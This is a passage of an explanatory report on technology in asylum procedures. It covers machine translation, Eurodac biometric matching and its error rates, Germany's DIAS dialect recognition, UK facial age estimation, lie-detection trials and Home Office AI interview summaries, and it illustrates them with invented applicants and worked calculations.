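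Google told the Foundation that it rigorously tested its translation tool in all 133 languages it then supported. Even rigorous tests may not cover asylum interviews, because a test on ordinary text would include few statements about militias. The report also found little transparency about how far US immigration authorities relied on such tools, so it is impossible to calculate how often such cases occur.

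A recent rule change has made written errors in US asylum cases more dangerous. Common Dreams (2026) reported in *New Trump Asylum Rule Would Send Hundreds of Thousands of Applicants Straight to Deportation Proceedings* that officials may now skip the asylum interview and send an applicant to an immigration judge based on the paperwork alone. The government estimates this could affect up to 444,724 pending cases and about 132,000 new applicants a year. Someone in Carlos's position might not get the interview in which an official could have asked why the city was wrong.

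### Human interpreters get things wrong too

The Home Office interview guidance describes several ways interpreting can go wrong. An interpreter may paraphrase a question about nationality so that a stateless person appears to claim a country. One who fears committing blasphemy may refuse to repeat what the applicant said about religion. The only available word for a gay or transgender person may be an insult, so the guidance tells interviewers to agree on terms with the interpreter beforehand. It also lists the interpreter's ability to convey answers accurately among the factors that can affect a credibility assessment.

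None of this establishes an error rate. An interviewer who doesn't speak Pashto is no better at spotting a fluent mistake by a human than one by a machine. An interpreter who speaks the wrong dialect, or who tidies up a halting answer, can do as much damage as a bad app. The argument for human interpreters therefore depends mainly on how people repair mistakes.

An interpreter can ask the speaker to repeat a missed word or explain what "Ramadan" refers to. At the start of a UK interview, the interviewer must confirm that the claimant understands the interpreter, and must find a replacement or postpone if the two can't communicate well enough. Skilled interpreters can convey the nuances of a dialect, according to EUAA's *Section 3.10. Interpretation services*. They also know when a task is beyond their ability, and professionals are supposed to say so.

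The Lowy Institute commentary argues that AI can't recognise context or detect distress, confusion or hesitation. The first claim is too sweeping for current language models, which do use earlier sentences when they translate. Developers could also program a system to ask for clarification when two readings are almost equally likely. They would have to test whether it asks at the right moments, since a model can give a high probability to a wrong reading and so fail to ask. The point about hesitation is stronger. Text-based translation discards the pause before an answer, which may be the interviewer's only cue that the applicant has more to tell.

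Using a human interpreter isn't enough if that person is unsuitable. The EUAA reported that a Belgian court found the authority should not have used the accelerated procedure for an applicant whose only interpreter at the interview was a nephew on the phone. Even if a relative speaks the right dialect perfectly, the applicant may be very reluctant to describe a rape to them.

### The right to an interpreter

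The European Union's Asylum Procedures Regulation requires the authority to provide an interpreter for every personal interview who can ensure "appropriate communication" between the applicant and the interviewer. They must speak in the applicant's preferred language unless the applicant understands another language and can communicate clearly in it. Halima should therefore get a Zaghawa interpreter unless her Arabic is good enough for the interview.

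The European Union's older *Council Directive 2005/85/EC* (2005) set a lower standard. It allowed the authority to use a language that the applicant "may reasonably be supposed to understand" and could communicate in. The UK wrote that directive into its own law and is not bound by the new Regulation. Home Office staff who can't find an interpreter in the claimant's preferred language may use another if there is evidence that the claimant is proficient in it, such as past schooling or a job abroad. A claimant who won't continue in a language that the Home Office considers good enough risks having their claim refused for non-compliance.

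The article doesn't specify whether an "interpreter" must be a person or can be software. Adensamer and Jung, on Verfassungsblog, read it as a right to human translation, and its details support them. States must prefer trained interpreters and make them aware of the key terms of asylum law. Where possible, they must also provide an interpreter of the sex the applicant prefers. These duties make little sense for a program. A government that wanted to use a device alone, as the Czech amendment might permit, would have to argue that the device is an interpreter within the meaning of the article. It would not have to argue this if it used the device alongside a human interpreter.

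The Regulation also offers an alternative when nobody nearby speaks the language. Under its preamble, interviews may be held by video when an interpreter with specialised skills has to take part remotely. A remote interpreter may be hard to hear but can still ask what a word meant. Authorities should compare software with this option before comparing it with having no interpreter at all.

After the interview, the applicant may comment on incorrect translations in the written record, with an interpreter's help if necessary. If there is doubt about what she said, the audio recording prevails. This is valuable because a second interpreter can listen to Halima's own words and hear that Ramadan was a name. But the Regulation keeps the old exception for recordings that count as evidence on appeal, so the authority need not always ask her to check the record. A mistake may then go unnoticed until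 after a refusal, when she has to persuade someone to listen to the recording.

In the UK, staff should read the transcript over with the claimant only in exceptional circumstances, and must refuse requests to play back the recording. The claimant can ask for a copy. If she can't read English and has no adviser, she may end up checking the transcript with a translation app on her phone.

### Where mistakes are cheap to correct

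The case for software is much stronger outside the interview. Messages about appointments use a small vocabulary, so the office can write a template, have a human translate it, and let software fill in the time and place. If a mistake gets through and someone turns up on the wrong day, it is easy to fix only if the office accepts the explanation and books another appointment. The Home Office normally treats a claim as withdrawn when the claimant misses an interview without an acceptable reason, so an authority that sends machine-translated invitations should keep the original message and accept a bad translation as a reason.

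Sorting documents is another sensible use. A rough translation can show that one paper is a birth certificate and another a bus timetable, and the caseworker can send the first to a human translator. Keeping the rough version in the file as evidence is dangerous. UK claimants have to supply English translations of their foreign documents, and the translator needs no particular qualification, so some will presumably use an app. Under the guidance, interviewers may ask where a translation came from and how the claimant knows it is accurate. The same questions are worth asking about the authority's own machine translations.

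Machine translation is riskier at first contact than it looks. If an app garbles directions to a doctor, the person can point or try again. But an asylum application begins when someone expresses, in any words, a fear of persecution or serious harm on return. If an app turns "I am afraid to go back" into "I don't want to go back", a border guard may not realise that the person has asked for protection. The Regulation requires officials to ask expressly when they are in doubt, but a fluent mistranslation may give them no reason to doubt.

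Registration comes between first contact and the interview. The applicant has a right to an interpreter at this stage too, but only where the authority can't otherwise ensure appropriate communication, and a government could argue that a good app ensures it. An interviewer later compares the applicant's account with the names, dates and family details recorded at registration. A cautious authority could let software help with the form and then have an interpreter confirm those entries by phone, which would take minutes.

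Software might also be used to check the human interpreter's work. It could translate the recording afterwards and mark places where its version differs from the interpreter's on a name, a date or a negative, so that a second interpreter listens only to those. This could catch mistakes that everyone in the room missed if the software handles the language well, but in Pashto, where it gets one word in three wrong, it would mark nearly every sentence.

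## What does a fingerprint or face match prove?

A correct match shows that two records came from the same person. It doesn't depend on an interpreter, and countries report few false matches from fingerprint searches in the EU's asylum database. But a match doesn't confirm the name, birthplace or nationality stored with the prints, since people supplied and typed in those details.

### From a finger to a score

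A scanner or camera captures an image, and software reduces it to a template, a compact description of the features that differ between people. For a fingerprint, these are mainly the points where a ridge ends or splits. For a face, the template is a list of numbers produced by a neural network trained on many photographs so that pictures of the same person give similar lists. *An eye for an ‘I’* (Nalbandian, 2022) explains that iris scanners light the eye with infrared, measure roughly 240 features and encode them as a string of bits.

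Two scans of one finger never produce identical templates, because the finger presses harder or sits at a different angle. The software therefore calculates a similarity score and applies a cut-off:

match if similarity score ≥ threshold

Two kinds of error follow. A false match links two different people, and a false non-match fails to link two scans of the same person. Testers measure them separately:

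false match rate = different-person comparisons that reach the threshold ÷ all different-person comparisons

false non-match rate = same-person comparisons that miss the threshold ÷ all same-person comparisons

Raising the threshold reduces false matches but increases false non-matches. Better software or cleaner scans can reduce both errors, but with the same system and scans, someone has to choose which error to reduce at the expense of the other. A false match could attach a stranger's earlier asylum claim to Halima, while a false non-match could hide a claim she had made or keep a lost child from being linked to an earlier record. An asylum office learns very little from a supplier's claim of "99.9% accuracy" unless the supplier also gives both error rates at the same threshold.

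### One comparison or eight million

Verification compares a scan with one stored record. *Automated decision-making and artificial intelligence at European borders* (Yang, Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues, 2024) describes how this works at airport e-gates. Software compares the traveller with the face or fingerprint data in the passport, and an officer takes over if the comparison fails. Halima has no passport to compare her with, so officials have to use identification, which means searching a whole database for anyone who matches.

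Identification gives the software far more chances to be wrong. Suppose a database holds 8 million records, none of them Halima's, and the false match rate is one in a billion per comparison. The chance that at least one record matches her anyway is:

1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000,000)^8,000,000 ≈ 0.8%

An authority that ran 800,000 such searches would get a false candidate in about 6,400 of them.

These figures are invented. The formula also assumes that comparisons are independent, meaning that a false match with one record doesn't make a false match with another more likely. Real errors cluster, because a smudged print may resemble many others and sisters may have similar faces. If the average rate stays the same, clustering doesn't change the total number of false candidates, but they appear in fewer searches.

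Real systems can also combine several fingers, compare a second part of the body, or send a possible match to a human expert. UNHCR's system stores ten fingerprints and two irises and needs at least two of them to identify someone. Its matching software comes from the consultancy Accenture. According to Nalbandian, Accenture's patent describes applying a separate threshold to each of two samples.

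Software that works well at an airport may be useless for searching a database. At a false match rate of one in 10,000, an e-gate would let through one in 10,000 people who tried a stranger's passport. A search of 8 million records at that rate would return about 800 false candidates.

How much an official should trust a candidate match also depends on how many of the people searched have an earlier record. If a third of them do, the 800,000 searches could find about 267,000 true matches alongside the 6,400 false ones, and about 2% of candidate matches would be wrong. If one in a hundred does, the same software would find at most 8,000 true matches, and about 44% of candidate matches would be wrong.

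### Eurodac since June 2026

Eurodac began operating in January 2003, according to the European Policy Centre (2025), a Brussels think tank. A new version replaced it on 12 June 2026. According to eu-LISA, the EU agency that runs it, the new system handles facial images as well as fingerprints and connects to the shared biometric matching service.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1358* (2024) requires officials to take the fingerprints and facial image of every asylum applicant aged six or over. Under the old system, the minimum age was 14. In the ordinary procedure, officials have 72 hours after registering the application to send the data. They add names and aliases, nationality, date and place of birth, sex, and details of any identity document, with a scanned copy if there is one. They may later add that the claim failed, or that the person could threaten internal security.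 The security entry requires that the person is violent or unlawfully armed, or that there are clear signs of involvement in terrorism or certain other serious crimes.

Halima's record would stay in Eurodac for ten years unless she became an EU citizen first. The database also covers people who never ask for asylum, including those caught crossing the border irregularly, found staying illegally or registered after a rescue at sea. The old system kept irregular crossers' fingerprints for 18 months and did not store those of people staying illegally. The new one keeps both groups' records for five years.

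Asylum and immigration authorities submit a scan and receive any matches, but they can't browse other countries' records. Visa and travel-authorisation officials can consult the data for their own checks. Police may search only in a specific case involving terrorism or another serious crime, normally after checking other databases. A separate verifying authority must approve the request, though in an emergency it can do this after the search. Europol, the EU's police agency, faces similar conditions. eu-LISA's *Eurodac Annual Statistics 2025* counted 362 searches by national police and 741 by Europol, a tiny share of the traffic. Those numbers may grow, since the new law was partly meant to broaden and simplify police access.

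When a search finds a match, or "hit" in EU law, Eurodac sends the searching country the data from every matching record and links the records as belonging to one person. If Halima's fingerprints match an earlier entry from Italy, the authority may ask Italy to take responsibility for her. She could then face a transfer before any caseworker has considered what happened in Darfur. If the match is false, a stranger's refusal or security flag may be linked to her.

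Human checks are the safeguard against false matches, but the rules now require them for fewer fingerprint hits. In a report on Eurodac's operation in 2007, the European Commission noted that countries had to verify all hits immediately. The European Union's current rules require a fingerprint expert only "where necessary", which the preamble explains as cases of doubt, such as when the two records give different sexes or the faces don't correspond. An expert must always check a hit based only on a face. The difference is reasonable if fingerprints are much more reliable. But a false fingerprint match between two women who look roughly alike may raise no doubt and so never reach an expert.

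### How often Eurodac gets it wrong

Countries reported 173 false hits in 2024, according to eu-LISA's *Eurodac Annual Report 2024*. They submitted about 1.17 million sets of fingerprints that year to search for asylum applicants and people staying illegally, so they reported roughly one false hit per 6,800 searches. That rate is less than a fiftieth of the rate in the invented example.

The count of false hits in Eurodac includes only errors that somebody noticed and reported. The European Commission recorded the first false hit from a ten-finger search in 2007, four years after Eurodac opened, but countries had no duty to report false hits at the time. Reported false hits rose from 111 in 2022 to 212 in 2023, while traffic grew by only about a fifth. More diligent reporting, poorer scans or worse matching could explain the rest of the increase.

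The count also leaves out false non-matches, where the software fails to link two scans of the same person. Nobody receives an alert when this happens, so its frequency can't be measured from daily use of Eurodac. eu-LISA would have to run test searches for people whose earlier records it already knew about.

After a country reports a false hit, technicians unlink the two records. Under the new rules, the country must also erase the result and notify eu-LISA within three working days. The published totals don't include case histories, so they don't show whether any of the 173 people lost time, went to the wrong country or had to explain somebody else's asylum claim before the error was corrected.

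Late data causes more mistakes than false matching does. Suppose one country takes Halima's fingerprints but delays sending them. She travels on and applies again in a second country, which sends its set immediately. The fingerprints match, but Eurodac shows the second application as the earlier one, and the wrong country may become responsible for her. eu-LISA counted 1,246 of these "wrong hits" in 2024, about seven times the number of false hits, and 953 of them came from Hungary. Delays also caused 614 missed hits, mostly involving data from Croatia, in which the record of a border crossing arrived after the asylum search that should have found it.

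An applicant who suspects a mistake can ask to see her data and have it corrected. She has to supply her biometrics again with the request, and only the country that entered the data can change it. If that country disagrees, it must explain why in writing and tell her how to complain or go to court. Few people ask to see their data. Eurodac logged 419 requests for access in 2024, of which 299 came from France and 120 from the other thirty countries combined.

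### Worn fingers, children and unequal errors

Heavy manual work, burns and some skin conditions can wear down or scar the ridges that fingerprint software uses. Yang and colleagues note that fingerprint systems may also work badly for children, and cite guitarists as an example of adults with worn fingertips. eu-LISA reported that Eurodac rejected 27,481 sets of prints for poor quality in 2025, about 3% of those it received for storage. Officials must retake rejected prints. A poor scan that passes the quality check may be a bigger problem, because it can lower the similarity score enough that the system misses a true match and nobody notices.

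If officials can't get usable fingerprints, the law requires them to search with a facial image, but only after they have tried every other option, because lawmakers considered fingerprints more accurate. People with damaged hands, for example from years of farm or building work, will therefore depend more often on the weaker method. Under European Union rules, being unable to give biometrics for reasons beyond one's control should not count against an asylum claim. But an official who thinks someone damaged their fingertips on purpose may treat it as a refusal to cooperate, so a wrong guess could harm an honest applicant.

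In 2019, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which runs widely used public tests of face-matching software, reported that many algorithms produced false matches much more often for some groups, including women, children, older people, and people from East and West Africa and East Asia. The gap varied greatly between algorithms, and developers have since replaced most of those versions. The result is a good reason to test for such gaps, but it is little evidence of how large they are in Eurodac.

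A small difference between groups in the error rate for a single comparison becomes a larger one in a search of many records. If the false match rate in the worked example were ten times higher for comparisons among young Sudanese women, and all 8 million records belonged to that group, the share of searches with a false candidate would rise from 0.8% to nearly 8%. Eurodac's records come from many countries, so the real effect would be smaller. But a test in which most comparisons pair people of different ages, sexes and origins would overstate how well the software can tell Halima from another 26-year-old Zaghawa woman. The authority needs the error rate for comparisons between people that similar, which can't be worked out from Eurodac's published false-hit totals because they aren't broken down by sex, age or nationality.

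Face matching can also miss true matches more often for some groups than for others. A badly lit photograph loses detail, and a camera set up for lighter skin may underexpose a darker face. Better lighting and a second photograph are cheap remedies, but only if the software detects the problem or the official notices it while the person is still there.

Children make both methods harder. Officials can register a girl at six and keep her record until she is 16, by which time her face will have changed a great deal. All of eu-LISA's false-hit figures up to 2024 come from a system that took only fingerprints, and only from people aged 14 and over. They are no evidence of how well Eurodac matches a six-year-old, or anyone's face. (Using a face to estimate age is a separate technique, with its own errors.)

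### What a match is good for

Matches mainly help authorities find earlier claims. In 2025, eu-LISA counted 335,843 matches between new asylum applications and older ones, including 210,471 in which the older record came from another country. A name search would miss many of these because spellings vary.

eu-LISA found that 36% of applications in 2024 came from people who had already applied in the previous ten years. The EUAA's share for 2025 is much lower, partly because it counts repeat applications more narrowly. A second application doesn't prove abuse, since the applicant may have new evidence or may have moved to join a sister in another country before the first country reached a decision.

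A match can also help the applicant. In 2024, about 32,600 matches linked a new application to the record of someone who already had protection. For an applicant without papers, such a match is evidence that another country has accepted her claim. A mismatch can be just as useful if her name is common and officials have confused her with somebody on a watch list.

A fingerprint or face match may let people who have lost their documents recover an official identity. UNHCR began using its biometric system in 2015, and Nalbandian describes its purpose as giving refugees identity documents that they and the organisations helping them could easily access. If UNHCR had registered Halima in a camp in Chad as a refugee from Darfur, and the asylum authority could obtain that record, a scan could connect her to an account she gave long before she reached Europe. The European rules similarly justify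 registering young children on the grounds that the data may help to trace missing children and relatives in other countries.

These benefits depend on people trusting the system with data they can't replace. Nalbandian points out that someone whose iris data is stolen can't get new irises. For a refugee fleeing a government that persecutes her, a leak could be dangerous for the rest of her life.

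### What a match leaves open

Suppose Halima has told the caseworker that she is 26 and Sudanese, but her fingerprints match an Italian record for a woman named Halimah, a citizen of Chad born in 1998. An expert confirms the match, so Halima is almost certainly the woman Italian officials registered.

The match doesn't show which nationality is correct. An official in a crowded port may have recorded the country she had travelled from as her citizenship. An interpreter who spoke another dialect may have misunderstood her. She may also have lied, then or now. The caseworker needs to ask her about the difference, and ask Italy who registered her, in what language, and whether they saw any document. If Italy copied the entry from an earlier form, the two matching records are only one piece of evidence.

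Even a correct name and nationality would settle only part of the claim. A real Sudanese passport would show where Halima comes from, but not whether militiamen killed her brother or would attack her if she returned. If she concealed an earlier application, the caseworker may take that into account when judging her credibility, but it would not show whether she is in danger. People who are in danger at home also break travel rules and sometimes lie to officials.

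A search that finds nothing proves still less. Halima may be new to Europe, or the software may have missed her, an old record may have expired, or another country may not have sent its data yet. That last possibility was a practical concern in the summer of 2026. Biometric Update's *Eurodac rollout exposes uneven readiness across EU* reported that, 11 days before the launch, only 11 of the 27 member states had declared the new system fully set up. On launch day Eurodac malfunctioned during an update, and Reuters' *EU asylum database malfunctions on migration pact launch day* (2026) quoted the Dutch immigration service as saying it had not been fully operational even before that. eu-LISA (2026) described the June launch as the first phase. A caseworker who reads "no hit" on a file from those weeks should repeat the search before treating Halima as a first-time applicant.

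## Can software tell age, origin or honesty from a face or voice?

Software can roughly estimate a person's age from a photograph and their dialect from a recording. No good evidence shows that it can tell whether they are lying. These uses differ from fingerprint matching because there is often no second record to check the answer against. If Eurodac links Halima to the wrong woman, an expert can compare the two sets of prints and see the mistake. If a program estimates that a boy without papers is 19, there may be no birth certificate to show that he is 17.

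Developers train these programs on recordings or photographs of people whose dialect or age they know. The program then matches a new person to the people in that set they most resemble. A pattern that holds for most people can still be wrong for a particular person. Authorities use these tools mostly on people whose age or origin is in doubt, so many errors stay hidden because nobody learns the right answer.

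### Germany's dialect software

The German asylum office, BAMF, has used a program called DIAS since 2017 to estimate where applicants come from. According to Manzotti's *A European language detection software to determine asylum seekers’ country of origin*, BAMF introduced it after large numbers of asylum seekers arrived in 2015 and 2016, and after a scandal over a German far-right extremist who had obtained subsidiary protection by posing as a Syrian.

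BAMF normally uses DIAS when a person without a valid passport lodges an application. An official dials an internal number, and the applicant spends about two minutes describing a picture over the phone in their mother tongue. The software measures how the person pronounces sounds, how often each sound occurs and how the sentences are built. It then compares these measurements with a statistical model of each dialect and calculates how probable each dialect is. Juliane Beck's *Where Are You Really From?* (Verfassungsblog, 2026) gives an example result of 85% Gulf Arabic, 10% Levantine and 5% Maghrebi.

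The report goes into the applicant's file, and the caseworker can use it to prepare questions about origin. If it conflicts with the applicant's account, the caseworker is supposed to raise this in the interview. If serious doubts remain, BAMF can commission a linguist in exceptional cases, who works from a new recording.

DIAS has models for five groups of Arabic dialects (Egyptian, Gulf, Iraqi, Levantine and Maghrebi) and for Dari and Farsi, two forms of Persian. It labels anything else "other language" or "other dialect". Halima's mother tongue is Zaghawa, so the most accurate result DIAS could give is "other language". DIAS also has no model for the Arabic of Sudan or Chad, so if she spoke Arabic instead, it might return "other dialect" or give a high probability to the nearest model it has, perhaps Egyptian. Neither result would help a caseworker who needs to know which side of the border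 she comes from.

### How often DIAS is wrong

The main figures come from two written answers that the German government gave to parliament. *Einsatz von Dialekterkennungssoftware im Bundesamt für Migration und Flüchtlinge* (Bundesregierung, August 2022) reports 9,923 uses of the software in 2020 and 15,052 in 2021, when it cost €831,060, or about €55 per use. *Einsatz von IT-Assistenzsystemen und Künstlicher Intelligenz im Bundesamt für Migration und Flüchtlinge* (Bundesregierung, November 2023) reports 29,632 uses in 2022 and 22,947 in the first half of 2023.

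Both answers also give recognition rates, the share of speech that DIAS identified correctly in BAMF's own tests. The error rates in the table are 100% minus those rates.

| Language | Training recordings, 2022 | Error rate in BAMF's tests |
|---|---|---|
| Arabic (five dialect groups) | 13,441 | About 20% until 2020, 15% in 2022, 13% in 2023 |
| Dari and Farsi | 2,373 | 27% in 2022 |
| Pashto | 5,404 | 22% in 2022 |

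BAMF added Pashto in July 2022 and dropped it in April 2023. The Arabic rate covers all five groups together, so it could hide a weak one. BAMF had nearly six times as many training recordings for Levantine as for Iraqi. (A much worse figure also circulates: EuroMeSCo gives DIAS a success rate of 35%, but that number belongs to a separate German program that transliterates Arabic names.)

In BAMF's latest tests, about one in eight DIAS results was wrong. The German government denies that DIAS has an "error rate" at all, because the result is only one hint among many. But how caseworkers should use a result doesn't affect whether it is correct.

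In real cases, BAMF records only whether the report supported what the applicant had said. In 2022, 22% of reports did not. A program that gets 13–27% of speakers wrong would contradict a similar share of applicants even if they had all told the truth, so the 22% should not be read as a rate of lying.

The share of applicants wrongly contradicted by DIAS, among all those it contradicts, depends on how many applicants lie, which nobody knows. Suppose 950 of 1,000 Arabic speakers tell the truth about their origin. If DIAS gets 13% of them wrong and correctly flags 87% of the 50 who lie, its results will contradict about 124 honest applicants and 44 dishonest ones. Nearly three-quarters of the people contradicted would be honest. If 200 of the 1,000 lied, that share would fall to about 37%.

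Reports failed to support 36% of Sudanese applicants in 2020, 46% in 2021 and 71% in the first half of 2022, when the figure for Moroccans was 3%. The lack of a Sudanese model could explain this, but the percentages are probably based on very few cases. The Bundesregierung left out any nationality with fewer than ten counted cases. It left out stateless people in 2021 for this reason, although they accounted for about 100 uses of DIAS that year, so the results must cover only a fraction of all uses. The 71% could be 12 people out of 17. The figure for Yemenis rose from 9% to 72% over the same two periods, with no explanation.

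An independent evaluation would help, and Germany has been promising one for years. BAMF had expected results in 2018, but later wrote in reply to an information request that an evaluation was still planned (BAMF, 2022). A technical university in Nuremberg carried one out in 2024, but the results had not appeared by June 2026, according to Beck's Verfassungsblog post. She adds that BAMF last properly checked the quality of its training data in 2023.

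### Why a dialect doesn't establish nationality

Even a perfect dialect recogniser could not show which country an applicant is a citizen of. People learn to speak from their family, neighbours and schoolmates, whereas nationality is a legal status. The EUAA accepts in its guidance, which Manzotti quotes, that language analysis shows a place where the applicant "has socialised", not nationality as such. If Halima had grown up in a refugee camp in Chad, she might speak Arabic like a Chadian and still be a citizen of Sudan.

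Dialects also cross borders. Many people in eastern Syria speak much like their neighbours in Iraq, which may account for some of the 29% of Syrians whose stated origin DIAS reports did not support in early 2022. Linguists cited by EuroMeSCo note that people adapt their speech to the listener and pick up new sounds on a long journey, while the dialect at home keeps changing.

*When Your Voice Becomes Evidence* (Vallorani, 2026) suggests that the software may do worse for minorities and people from remote areas because even linguists know only part of how people speak in some regions at war, such as parts of Afghanistan. It also criticises Germany for not disclosing where most of its voice data came from. The 2022 answer does name the suppliers, mainly a consortium at the University of Pennsylvania, but it doesn't show which towns or minorities the speakers came from. An outsider would need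 that information to test Vallorani's concern.

Manzotti also objects that BAMF runs the test before the interview, so the software's result is on file before the applicant has explained anything. She thinks BAMF applies a double standard too, because it uses DIAS whenever it can't establish nationality beyond doubt, yet takes account of the result even though the tool is often wrong. She would rather have caseworkers ask where the applicant's parents were citizens, and whether the applicant has tried to get papers or ever had rights reserved for nationals.

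Her questions are better evidence of nationality, though they also depend on the applicant's word. DIAS may have some value in cases like the one that prompted it, since Levantine and Maghrebi Arabic differ a great deal and a Moroccan posing as a Syrian would have trouble hiding his dialect. A mismatch in such a case is a fair reason to ask more questions but a poor reason to refuse anyone, and caseworkers may give it more weight than BAMF intends.

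Several governments want similar tools. Austria plans to introduce dialect recognition, and the Netherlands has its CELIA project. Both joined six other countries in talks on a German-led pilot, for which BAMF sent anonymised recordings to the Netherlands. Beck calls Germany the only country actively using such technology, perhaps because she counts CELIA as a pilot.

The EUAA has its own ten-year plan for a shared European tool, in which software would make the first assessment, backed by human analysts. Manzotti expects officials to use it during the seven-day screening at the border. An applicant can have an objection noted at that stage, but it doesn't affect the screening. If the software mistook a Syrian for an Egyptian, officials could send him into the border procedure, which has fewer safeguards, before any caseworker had interviewed him about his claim.

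### Estimating age from a photograph

An unaccompanied child who seeks asylum is entitled to care and schooling, and should not share a room with adult strangers. When someone without papers claims to be under 18, UK immigration officers have to decide quickly whether to treat them as a child. They may treat the person as an adult only if two officers independently find that the person's appearance and demeanour very strongly suggest they are "significantly over 18". In other doubtful cases, officers refer the person to a local authority as a child, and social workers often carry out a fuller assessment.

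The government wants to give the officers a software estimate of a person's age in addition to their own. The Home Office's *Facial age estimation* (2026), published on 29 May, is a guide to the technology. The software estimates age from a photograph in seconds. It doesn't identify the person or search a database.

The Home Office is testing the technology throughout 2026 and plans to introduce it at the border in 2027. EIN, a UK immigration law information service, reported in 2025 that ministers hoped to introduce it by 2026. The supplier, Akhter Computers, has a £322,000 contract, according to the Turkish news agency Anadolu (Solmaz, 2026). Officers are due to try the system on live cases in Dover, with a wider rollout in mid-2027.

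The only test figures in the guide come from the US standards institute, NIST, which has tested such programs on about 11 million photographs from visas, arrests, border crossings and immigration offices. The usual measure is the mean absolute error:

mean absolute error = sum of the gaps between estimated and true age ÷ number of people

The best programs' error in estimating age from visa photographs has fallen from 4.3 years to 3.1. According to the guide, even the top systems have an error of around 2.5 years at ages 16 to 18. POST, which writes science briefings for the UK Parliament, also treats this figure as a mean absolute error. The supplier Yoti reports an error of 1.3 years for ages 13 to 17, but that is the company's own result.

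### What 2.5 years means for a 17-year-old

Suppose Yusuf, another invented applicant, turned 17 on the day he reached Dover. Software with an average error of 2.5 years could still estimate his age as under 14½ or over 19½. If its errors follow a bell curve centred on the true age, more than four in ten will be larger than 2.5 years.

A bell curve with that average error has a standard deviation, a measure of spread, of about 3.1 years (2.5 × 1.25). The program would then estimate Yusuf's age at 18 or over about 37% of the time. Raising the cut-off makes the program less likely to class him as an adult, but it also classes more young adults as children. In the table, the same spread of errors is assumed for someone aged exactly 20.

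| Cut-off | 17-year-olds estimated at or above it | 20-year-olds estimated below it |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 37% | 26% |
| 21 | 10% | 63% |
| 25 | 0.5% | 94% |

Online shops often use a cut-off of 25 when selling products restricted to over-18s. This works because a 20-year-old the software flags can show a driving licence. Yusuf has no document to show, and neither does an adult of 20 who claims to be 17. A cut-off of 25 would be safe for nearly all children, but it would give officers almost no information about the young adults they find hardest to judge. The guide sets no figure, but says the tool can allow a margin of error similar to the one officers already apply.

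The calculation also assumes that the program overestimates as often as it underestimates. If it overestimated the age of boys of Yusuf's background by a year on average, his chance of an estimate of 18 or over would rise from 37% to 50%. The Home Office accepts that accuracy can vary with ethnicity, skin tone, sex, place of birth and image quality. NIST almost always found larger errors for female faces. The Home Office has tested leading programs on people of different ethnicities, but the guide doesn't include the results.

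The guide lists six world regions for NIST's photographs, and the Middle East is not among them, although Iranians, Iraqis and Syrians are among those who cross the Channel in small boats. It is also unclear whether a program tested on visa photographs would work as well on a boy who has just spent a night at sea. To test the tool for this use, researchers would need photographs taken at Dover of people whose ages were later established, with separate results for each sex and region of origin.

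### Compared with the officers' own judgment

Officers get ages wrong too. According to POST, they initially assessed 43% of the 6,400 cases in the year to March 2026 as adults. Of the people they judged to be adults in the second half of 2025, 17% later turned out to be children. If that share held all year, officers initially judged about 470 children to be adults. The UK's immigration inspector also found the decisions inconsistent.

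Comparing this 17% with the 37% in the worked example does not show that officers do better, because the 17% is a share of people judged to be adults and the 37% is a share of 17-year-olds. The later findings are also mostly judgments by social workers, who rarely have a birth certificate either. A fair trial would compare officers' decisions on the same cases with and without the estimate, and count children treated as adults separately from adults treated as children.

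The Home Office argues that the tool is quick, cheap and repeatable, and gives officers a check on their own judgment. It is less intrusive than bone X-rays or scans, which the government has stopped pursuing. Ministers also say that adults posing as children divert help from real children. As a safeguard, officers will make every decision and won't use the tool if they are satisfied that someone is a child.

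Human Rights Watch objected in 2025 that nobody had independently evaluated the technology in real-world settings. According to Local Government Lawyer, the British Association of Social Workers warned of "major safeguarding mistakes" and argued that social workers are best placed to assess age. The association represents people whose work the tool might affect, but its members have time to talk to the child. A coalition of refugee and children's organisations said the tool could create new risks for children unless it comes with robust safeguards, EIN reported.

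Human Rights Watch's objection seems the most serious, because a trial could answer it and the government has published none. In the meantime, officers could use a low estimate as a reason to treat someone as a child, but never use a high one as a reason to treat them as an adult. The software would then leave Yusuf no worse off. The drawbacks would be small. Some adults would benefit, and local authorities would have to assess more of them.

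### Lie detection

The EU funded the iBorderCtrl research project from 2016 to 2019, with trials involving Hungary, Greece and Latvia. An animated border guard on a screen asked travellers questions while software analysed their small facial movements for signs of deception. Officials did not use it to decide asylum claims. Adensamer and Jung list such lie detectors among the tools under discussion at EU level. They write on Verfassungsblog that scientific evidence doesn't support the claim that these facial movements reveal an intention to deceive.

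Age and dialect leave some trace in a face or voice, but psychologists have found no facial movement that reliably accompanies lying. This is a more basic problem for lie detection software than a high error rate. A program might detect tension, but Halima has good reason to be tense when she describes her brother's death to an official who may send her back. Someone who has rehearsed a false story may look calmer. Even if emotion recognition software correctly detected fear, it would not show what the person was afraid of.

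Lie-detection software is also hard to train because it needs examples of known lies. Researchers get these by asking volunteers to lie, but the volunteers, unlike asylum seekers, know they can safely go home afterwards. Asylum offices have no comparable collection from their own interviews, because in most interviews nobody can prove which statements were false.

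## What happens when AI summarises the interview for the caseworker?

AI summaries help caseworkers grasp the outline of a claim sooner and spend less time on the transcript, about a third less in British trials. Nobody has published evidence of how a bad summary affects a decision, because specialists in those trials removed the bad ones before caseworkers saw them. Caseworkers can check a summary against the transcript, whereas they often have nothing to check an age estimate against. But a full check requires reading the whole transcript, which takes up the time the summary was supposed to save.

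### What ACS and APS produce

The transcript of a British asylum interview can run to 50 pages or more. ACS condenses it into a short document that caseworkers can use to learn what the claim is about, or to refresh their memory after time away from the case. According to the Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025), the pilot version gave no references to the transcript because its designers wanted to keep the tool simple. A caseworker who doubted a sentence in the summary had to search the transcript for the answer it was based on.

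APS works like a chatbot. The caseworker types a question, and it finds and summarises relevant passages from the Home Office's country policy notes and its replies to earlier research requests. If Halima had claimed asylum in the UK, her caseworker might have asked APS what Zaghawa people face in Darfur. APS gives references, and caseworkers are supposed to open the full note.

Open Rights Group's *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026) objects that the country notes are themselves summaries, so APS produces summaries of summaries. A note might condense several reports into one sentence about attacks near a particular town in a particular month, and APS might then drop the town or the month. The notes are public, so Halima's lawyer could spot the mistake if it turned up in a refusal letter. A mistake in an ACS summary is harder to trace, because the Home Office doesn't show the summary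 to claimants.

### The 2024 pilots

The Home Office tested each tool in two decision-making units, which it chose because they were available. Some caseworkers in each unit used the tool, others worked as usual, and both groups logged details of their cases.

| | ACS | APS |
|---|---|---|
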